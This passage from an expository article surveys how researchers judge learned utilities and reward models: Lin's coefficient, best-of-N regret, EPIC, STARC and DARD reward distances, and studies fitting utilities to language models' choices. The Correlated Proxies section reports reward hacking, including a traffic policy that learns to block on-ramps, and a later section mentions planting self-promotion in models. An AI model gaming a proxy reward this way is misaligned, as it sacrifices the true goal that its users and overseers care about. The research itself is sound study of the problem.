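It equals 1 only if every learned utility equals the true one. A difference in mean or spread lowers it, as does scatter.

Before alignment, the original five options have a Pearson correlation of 0.994 but a Lin's coefficient of only 0.07. The low value comes almost entirely from the arbitrary zero and unit. After least-squares alignment, Lin's coefficient is also 0.994, but it then depends only on the Pearson correlation, so it adds no information.

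The zero and unit do matter for the method that was meant to report points but halved every value. Its Pearson correlation is 1, but Lin's coefficient is 0.57. The true utilities exceed the learned ones by 10 points on average, with limits of agreement from −5.5 to 25.5. Bland and Altman's plot of each difference against the average of the two measurements would show that the differences grow steadily from 0 to 20 as the utilities rise. The limits assume that the differences don't depend on the size of the utilities, so the plot is more informative than the limits here.

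So when a method has learned only from choices, the objection that correlation misses differences in zero and unit is weak. Bland and Altman's other objection still applies fully to learned utilities. As *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* recounts it, any two methods designed to measure the same thing should correlate well on a sample that varies widely, so a high correlation may mainly reflect how much the sample varies.

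## Does close agreement mean good decisions?

A correlation describes how well learned and true utilities agree over one set of cases. Someone who acts on a learned utility looks for cases where it is high, and the test may have included few of those. The important measure for decisions is regret, the true utility lost by acting on the learned utility instead of the true one, and it can be large even when the agreement is nearly perfect.

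### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw that makes the learned utility rank them above all the others, although they are really the worst. The learned utility ranks the other 99% perfectly. The learned and true utilities then order two random answers differently only if exactly one of them is flawed. This happens about 2% of the time, so pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

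Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned utility. If the batch contains any flawed answers, it keeps a flawed one. In the table, the good answers have true utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the flawed ones have a true utility of −10.

| N | Picks a flawed answer | Beats a random answer | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2% | 66% | 0.45 |
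| 10 | 10% | 82% | −0.13 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | −5.98 |

Every row uses the same learned utility, and only the amount of searching changes. With 100 draws, the chosen answer is usually worse than a random one.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse this kind of failure. They measure a learned utility by its pairwise win-rate error ε, the share of random pairs that it orders differently from the true utility, with a tie in only one of the two counting as half an error. In the example ε is about 0.02. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before, so errors that affect a share ε of ordinary pairs can affect up to Nε of the pairs that include the chosen answer. Up to a constant factor, the loss in win rate compared with any other policy is at most

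N · ε · ln(1/ε) + E.

E is large if the other policy often gives answers that are unlikely to appear among N draws. A larger N reduces E but increases the first term, so there is a best N, about 10 in the example. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing among sampled answers does better by more than a logarithmic factor.

Choosing at random from the top 1/M of the batch, instead of always taking the top-ranked answer, stops the damage from growing with N. This requires choosing a value for M. With M at 10, about 10% of the chosen answers in the example would be flawed and the win rate would stay at about 86% for any large batch.

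Earlier work had assumed a small squared error instead. Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the unit of utility, even though the unit doesn't affect the picks. Affine alignment would remove this dependence, but it would not correct for a curved relation between learned and true utilities that also leaves every pick unchanged. They also object that when people supply only comparisons, the numerical size of an error may not mean much.

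Pairwise error doesn't measure how bad the worst answers are, as the last two columns of the table show. Going from one draw to ten raises the win rate from 50% to 82% but lowers the average utility from 0.40 to −0.13, because a disastrous answer counts as only one loss in the win rate. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected true utility. Squared error would have revealed the problem here. Even if the learned utilities of all the good answers were exactly right, the flawed ones would push the root-mean-square error above 1.1, nearly four times the standard deviation of the good answers. Pairwise error seems the better measure for choosing between chatbot answers of ordinary quality, and squared error the better one if a few answers could do serious harm and the unit of utility is known.

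### A correlation that training breaks

Training a model to maximise a learned reward is another way of searching for high scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy reward is one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

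One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true goal is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive normally. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on normal driving provide little evidence of how the two rewards compare when a ramp is blocked.

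The same thing happened in all five of their tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
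| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty in the last column is for departing from the base policy. It comes from a theorem that links correlation to true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. χ² is the ratio of a case's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over cases drawn from the new policy, minus 1.

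Suppose a new policy keeps only the 1% of cases that the proxy scores highest. The ratio is 100 for each of them, so χ² is 99. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the proxy gain is 2.67 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.98, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.70. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound is −1.86, so the new policy could be much worse than the old one. With this much selection, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.96.

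The bound is sometimes exact. In the example of 101 options with one overrated, it allows for no gain over a random choice, and the chosen option is worth exactly the average.

The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty applies to changes in the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often situations and actions occur. The difference matters when small changes add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, both penalties apply to changes in the probabilities of answers, but χ² penalises very unlikely answers more heavily.

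The results in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. Someone without access to the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The theorem suggests a strength, but that strength depends on r, which also has to be estimated.

### Rewards over many steps

Plain correlation can also understate how well a learned reward guides decisions. Suppose a robot in a corridor earns 1 point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. A learned reward gives the same point, plus 1 for every step towards the door and minus 1 for every step away. The extra points cancel if the robot walks back and forth, so from a given starting point their total is the same for every route to the door. This is harmless potential shaping with no discounting, where the state function Φ is minus the distance to the door. Yet if 20 recorded steps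 include ten in each direction, one of which reaches the door, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.42.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports results that imply an even lower correlation, about 0.18, between the true reward and a shaped version of it in a simulation where a program steers around bouncing balls. Training on the shaped version produced an average true return (total reward) of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for training on the true reward, presumably because the shaped version gave the program feedback on the way to the goal.

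In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues solve this problem with a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step is to remove any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from state s to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and let M be the average of m over all states. The reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

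R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M.

Suppose shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s by 1. This also lowers m(s) by 1, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term with m(s′) cancels shaping changes for moves into a state, and the last term removes a constant.

The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation r of the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, the set of moves on which to compare them, with their weights. The third is to convert it into a distance:

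D = √((1 − r) / 2).

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Unlike 1 − r, it satisfies the triangle inequality. So if a stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.10 of the true one.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They took the coverage distribution from random movement, then trained new policies on each reward.

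| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Correlation it implies | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 1.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.997 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.991 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.35 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.999 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a smaller distance went with a better result, and this roughly held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. This gives the distance an advantage over the usual test, which is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it does. If the true order of three places is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B, the trained policy will go to A, and the mistake won't show until A is out of reach. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward.

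The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so the correlation is 0.999, but a policy trained on Mirage goes straight there. When the coverage distribution mixed random and expert movement, it included the spot more often, and the distance rose to 0.397.

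The reward learned from demonstrations failed for a related reason. The method trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy scored −5.4, close to the maximum. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward visited other parts of the maze and scored −27.3.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the learned reward's best policy is at most

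16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any move more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. K is huge for Mirage because its best policy keeps making moves that are extremely rare in the coverage distribution, so Mirage doesn't contradict the theorem.

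A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.9 and K equal to 1, the bound on regret is (16 · 0.1 / 0.1)‖R‖, or 16‖R‖. But when K is 1, both policies must make each move exactly as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The policies therefore earn the same return, and the actual regret is zero.

With a larger K, the policies can differ, but their returns can't exceed √K · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) in magnitude. Regret is therefore at most twice that, even if the learned reward is useless. The EPIC bound is tighter than this only if D is below 1/(8√K), which requires a correlation above 0.9997 when K is 100. The theorem shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, which plain correlation can't guarantee, but it doesn't help estimate the regret at a correlation of 0.98.

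Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *STARC*, which is that the bound compares regret with the size of the rewards rather than with how much reward a policy could gain or lose. Suppose a program presses one of two buttons at each step. The left button earns 1 point and the right button earns nothing. A coin flip then adds or subtracts 100 points, whichever button the program pressed. A learned reward scores the coin flips correctly but swaps the values of the two buttons. If the coverage distribution includes both buttons equally often, the correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. Yet a program trained on this reward always presses the wrong button, so it loses all the points it could have earned by choosing between them.

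STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is their replacement. One version first changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

the average over next states s′ of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ · V(s′),

where V(s) is the expected discounted total from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over next states removes luck, and the V terms remove shaping. The next step is to divide each reward by its overall size, and the last is to measure the distance between the two. In the button example, the coin flips average out. What is left is ½ for the left button and −½ for the right one under the true reward, and the opposite under the learned reward. With the usual Euclidean distance, the result is 2, the maximum.

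Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. If the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, choosing it over the other loses at most

U · (best true return − worst true return) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

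### Moves that can't happen

EPIC averages over moves between randomly drawn states, and many of those moves are impossible. The training data for a household robot never shows it jumping from one room to another, so the learned reward for that move could be anything. Wulfe and colleagues show that this matters in practice. With the bouncing balls, a reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, about what one would expect of two unrelated rewards, although a policy trained on it did very well. In a simulation of a robot arm, a reward learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but it led to a much lower average return (33 against 82).

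Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment, so it mostly uses possible moves. It gave the regression reward a distance of 0.028 with the bouncing balls and ranked the two robot-arm rewards correctly. But it needs a good model of the environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates. DARD has no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues show that impossible moves can still affect it.

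Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. STARC did clearly better, but outcomes in these environments were partly random, and averaging over luck should help most in that setting. In a robot-arm simulation too large for exact calculation, sampling noise inflated the STARC estimates. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to rank rewards but not to bound regret.

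The best measure depends on whether the environment might change and whether the reward is learned. If a robot will use the reward in many different buildings, it helps that EPIC doesn't depend on the environment, provided the reward gives sensible values for unfamiliar moves. A hand-written reward may do this, but a neural network often won't. If the environment is fixed and the reward is learned, STARC seems the better choice, with DARD as a fallback when a good model of the environment is available.

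### Similar weights, different routes

In robotics, the reward for a route is often a weighted sum of features, and researchers call the cosine between the learned and true weights "alignment". This is different from affine alignment.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example with two features, path length and jerkiness. The user's weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4, so both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. On one navigation task, the user's best route has a reward of −5.84. The first estimate leads to a route worth −5.92 and the second to one worth −6.36. When the researchers moved the goal, the second estimate led to the best possible route, worth −3.39, and the first to one worth −3.56.

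This happens because routes don't change smoothly with the weights. Small changes in the weights often leave the best route unchanged, until at some point the planner switches to the other side of an obstacle and the reward jumps. Alignment doesn't depend on where these switches occur. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any alignment below 1, however close, there is no limit to how much reward the resulting route can lose.

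That describes the worst case, so they also simulated three tasks: navigating near people, driving, and serving drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights and treated each as an estimate of the others. For each user and task, they correlated alignment with relative reward, the share of the best possible reward that an estimate achieves. The average correlations were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.45, with individual correlations ranging from −0.39 to 0.96. Some tasks were so easy that most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 did nearly as well as possible. In one hard case, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 got less than a quarter of the normalised reward.

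The estimates were random, so most were much worse than a good learning method would produce. The average correlations therefore don't show how well alignment distinguishes between good estimates. The hard case is stronger evidence that high alignment isn't enough to ensure good decisions.

Measuring the reward directly also has a weakness, because the result depends on which version of the task is tested. The correlation between an estimate's relative reward on one version and on another averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. A low regret on one version is therefore only modest evidence of a low regret on another. Alignment doesn't depend on the version, so it makes sense to report it together with the regret on several test versions.

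### Do reward-model scores predict the trained model?

Researchers usually judge reward models for language models by their accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. The evidence is mixed on whether this accuracy predicts later results.

The best evidence for benchmarks comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which compared scores with later results for 113 reward models. The scores strongly predicted how well the reward models did at best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. Razin and colleagues similarly found that a reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for training another.

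*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found a much weaker link between its scores and later performance, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The two older benchmarks it compared had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. However, the reported values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If so, a random ranking would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

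Reward models with almost the same accuracy can produce very different results when used for training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B's was 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

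Lai and colleagues think the reasons behind a reward model's choices explain this. A reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points, and training would then produce bullet points. On the first benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, and the other benchmarks showed similar gaps. This account is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't rule out other causes. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so a reward model whose reasons resemble Gemini's would have an advantage.

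Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the score behind an answer's probability grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.145, about 21 times as fast as the best answer's rate of 0.007. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01, the mediocre answer's score falls, and the best answer's score grows faster than before. A benchmark would count this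 error against the reward model even though it helps training.

Other errors make little difference. An answer with a below-average reward generally doesn't gain probability, so exactly how low its reward is hardly matters, unless it is really the best answer. Errors about very unlikely answers are also mostly harmless for a fixed amount of training, which is the case the theorem covers. But the probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. More training therefore gives a rare, overrated answer more chance to become the main output, just as more draws give the flawed 1% more chance to be chosen in the best-of-N example.

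Shang and colleagues used these results to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In experiments with three families of language models, the new versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

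## How can recovery be judged when the true utilities are unknown?

Calculating a correlation, an aligned error or a regret requires the true utilities, and nobody knows these for a language model's own preferences. A researcher who fits utilities to a chatbot's repeated choices between a kayak and a horse has no correct values to check them against, and such values may not even exist. A simulated judge would have known utilities, but it isn't the model the researcher wants to study. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the true utilities, and each substitute tests only part of what a direct comparison would.

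### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order, and an outcome's win rate was the share of the 20 answers that favored it.

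The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about. It started with random pairs, fitted utilities, and then favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. The final fit used 8,965 pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own mean utility μ and variance σ²:

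P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Asking in both orders matters because language models often favour one letter. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and averaging the two orders improved predictions for many models. But an even split between the options could also mean that the model missed a real difference, as human judges can when they pay limited attention.

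### Comparing the scales of different models

The choices don't determine the zero or the unit of these utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues give no rule for setting them. The only clue is that they drew random utilities between −3 and 3 for a baseline, to match the scale of their real results. This is about the range expected from 500 normally distributed utilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, a blog post with code based on the same technique, standardises the means in this way and rescales the variances to match. The original study may have done the same.

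Other work holds the noise level constant. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets the standard deviation in Thurstone's model to 1. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which shows how current language models rank people, companies and countries, fits a Bradley-Terry model and converts each utility u to 1500 + 400 · u / ln(10). On this scale, which is the Elo scale from chess, a utility of zero becomes 1500 and a difference of one temperature becomes 174 points.

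The choice affects what we can learn from comparing two models. Suppose models P and Q rank three evenly spaced outcomes in the same order, but P picks the higher-ranked of two adjacent outcomes 84% of the time and Q does so 69% of the time.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, with the noise in a difference fixed at 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Utilities, standardised | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
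| Noise in a difference, standardised | 1.22 | 2.45 |

With the noise fixed, P's preferences seem twice as strong as Q's, though P may only be more consistent. Standardising makes their mean utilities identical, leaving the difference between the models only in the noise. A paper that standardises should therefore report the noise too.

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) compare models by their decisiveness, which doesn't depend on the normalisation. Decisiveness is the average over pairs of |2P − 1|, where P is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. It is 0% if every choice is a coin flip and 100% if every choice is certain. For the language model Qwen3-14B, it fell from 65.3% to 33.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which is like going from picking the better option 83% of the time to 67%. Nutter and colleagues interpret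 the fall as a loss of coherence, but weaker preferences with the same amount of noise would have produced the same number, because choices alone can't separate utility from temperature.

For a language model, the researcher sets part of the temperature. If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers, the log odds of "A" are the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters, divided by the sampling temperature. Halving the sampling temperature doubles the log odds, and so roughly doubles utilities fitted with fixed noise, without changing the model. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities they fitted at different sampling temperatures. But a correlation doesn't change when utilities are rescaled, so it could not have shown this effect.

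Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, set each model's average utility to zero. This hides any difference in how much the models like the average outcome on the list, which may be large. They also set the sampling temperature to 0, so that a model always gives its most likely answer. They describe this as matching Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, although that paper reports using 1.0 for most experiments. At 0, repeating a question with the options in the same order almost always gives the same answer, so a pair's win rate across both orders is nearly always 0%, 50% or 100%. The choices therefore contain little information about how far apart the utilities are.

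Models can also differ in what they already believe about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that believes cancer has been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a fairly low utility. No normalisation corrects for this. Rankings and correlations between models avoid the problem of units, but differences in belief still affect them.

### Predicting held-out choices

The usual test is to fit utilities to some pairs and use them to predict the model's choices on others. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues predicted the more frequent choice correctly in 92.0% of held-out pairs. When they fitted utilities to random answers, accuracy was 50.3%. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of pairs and got an average accuracy of 94.4% across seven newer models and four lists of outcomes, with a minimum of 88.9%.

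These results are good evidence that one ranking summarises most of a model's choices. Accuracy depends only on the order of the utilities, so the results aren't evidence about the spacing between them.

Testing the spacing requires comparing predicted and observed win rates. One way is to compute the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the fit gave to the choice the model made. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs* reports results for a small model, Llama 3.2, choosing between lotteries. On held-out pairs, the accuracy was 70.8% and the log loss was 0.590, only modestly better than the 0.693 for guessing.

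High accuracy is also easier to achieve on some lists than on others. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose between 144 teaching scenarios, with ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs. The fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the preferences, and 99.78% of sampled triples contained no cycle, well above the roughly 75% expected from random answers. The scenarios came in sets of three, one following an educational principle, one neutral and one violating it. Two thirds of the pairs therefore compare scenarios of different kinds, and a model that could only tell good teaching from bad would get most of these right.

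### Relations known in advance

Sometimes the correct order of a few options is obvious. Three of Zhou and Ackerman's lists described saving different numbers of people or animals, and saving more members of the same group should have a higher utility. They calculated the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility within each religion, species or country. The average was 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model and list was 0.9979.

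This check would detect a reversed scale, a programming error or very noisy answers. But a model can pass it just by identifying the larger number. It doesn't test the controversial comparisons, which are between groups, or the spacing between utilities. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one cockroach had a utility of −2.49, saving two had −2.13, and saving 60 had −1.94. These utilities pass the check because they are in the right order, even though the second cockroach adds almost twice as much utility as the next 58 together.

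Lotteries can be used to check the spacing of utilities. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should be halfway between its utilities for $100 and $0. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to such lotteries and compared them with the averages of the outcomes' utilities. The discrepancy was smaller for more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.87 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is better evidence of meaningful spacing than any accuracy figure, because stretching one end of the scale would move the halfway points. A large discrepancy is harder to interpret, since the spacing could be wrong or the model could be averse to risk. The size of the discrepancy also depends on the unit of utility, so utilities must be normalised in the same way before models are compared.

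### Agreement between separate fits

Another approach is to repeat the whole measurement under different conditions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the labels "A" and "B", and inserted long software logs before the question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these conditions.

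Their baseline was a set of random utilities, which is easy to beat. Any two sensible judges would prefer $500,000 to an asteroid impact, so their utilities will correlate even if they disagree about everything controversial. A better baseline comes from another of their experiments, in which a language model played different politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

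If two fits have independent errors of the same size and correlate at r, each should correlate at √r with what they have in common. For example, a correlation of 0.90 between fits implies a correlation of about 0.95 with the common part. But the common part includes any mistake that affects both fits. If a model's answers reflect the same misunderstanding of the question in every language, all seven fits will agree on the wrong utilities.

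### Models with planted preferences

Researchers can also train a model to have a known preference and check whether the method finds it. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. For each question, a larger model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and their votes gave the target probabilities. On 2,550 test questions, the trained model agreed with the majority vote 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training.

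This shows that training can change choices in a predictable way, but it doesn't test whether utilities were recovered, because the study compared choices with votes rather than fitted utilities with planted ones. The votes of a mixed group of citizens also may not correspond to a single list of utilities.

Nutter and colleagues planted four behaviours, including concern for animal welfare and self-promotion, by training models on documents that describe them. An AI judge then scored the models' responses. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average score for showing the planted behaviour from 24.5 to 60.9 out of 100, but it also halved the model's decisiveness. Another method trains an earlier version of the model and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished one. It raised the score to 53.6 and left decisiveness at 44.5%. So planting a preference can disturb the model's other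 preferences, which makes it harder to know what a fit should recover.

A full test would train a model on choices generated from known utilities, fit utilities to its answers on new pairs, and compare the fitted utilities with the known ones after affine alignment. Neither study did this. Success would mainly show that the method works on preferences instilled by training on such choices, and preferences that arise from ordinary training might have a different structure.

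### Behaviour when something is at stake

If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, they should predict its behavior outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, these are still questions about preferences, and the answers have no consequences.

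Zhou and Ackerman designed a harder test. They fitted utilities for seven language models on four lists of outcomes, covering religions, animals, countries and government policies. Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries from prompts that differed only in the outcome offered, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third.

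Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. They judged 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and list. More than half ended in ties, which the win rates exclude.

Three further comparisons tested whether the set-up could detect any change in quality. The first added a strong appeal to do well to the prompt. The second described the model as "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The third compared a prompt that offered a harmful outcome with one that offered nothing.

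| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 25 showed a clear benefit from the appeal and none showed one from the promised high-utility outcome. The appeal also changed the text, for instance making incident reports 66 words longer on average. No effect of the promised outcome on any measured feature survived correction for multiple comparisons.

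Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The models had room to improve, because the appeal improved their work, but high-utility outcomes did no better than the prompt without the appeal (48.6%). Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. Larger utility gaps didn't produce more wins. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of the high-utility entry winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.

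Two problems weaken the evidence on gap size. Choices sampled at temperature 0 give little information about the spacing between utilities, so the measured gaps may be inaccurate. The analysis also pools seven models and treats one unit of utility as the same for all of them. The main comparison avoids both problems because it uses only each model's own ranking.

The result for harmful outcomes, however, shows that a promised outcome can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman attribute this to training, which probably taught the models to avoid such outcomes. But they chose the harmful outcomes separately and did not fit utilities to them. Perhaps the models respond to trained prohibitions rather than to utility, or perhaps only outcomes with extremely low utilities make a difference. Fitting utilities to the harmful outcomes would help decide between these explanations.

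A model with real preferences also may not write better for a cause it likes. Many people do their job equally well whoever benefits, and developers train language models to be helpful regardless of the user's aims. The models also might not have believed the sponsor was real. The study is therefore strong evidence that these utilities don't work as incentives for writing quality, but weaker evidence that they have no influence on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. These results suggest that fitted utilities predict what a model will choose or recommend better than they predict how hard it will work.

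### What does a good fit mean?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that become more coherent as models grow. Their evidence includes the accuracy of the fits, the lottery results and the models' internal activations. In larger models, a linear function of the activations for a single outcome predicts choices almost as well as the fitted utilities do, so the model's representation of an outcome contains information about whether the model will choose it over others. But the researchers trained this function on the same choices, so it can't independently confirm what the choices mean.

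Zhou and Ackerman think a coherent ranking is only a regularity in how models answer such questions and shouldn't be mistaken for desires.

The dispute is sharpest over exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve u = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This conclusion doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, because changing them affects both countries' curves equally. But if two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

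exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

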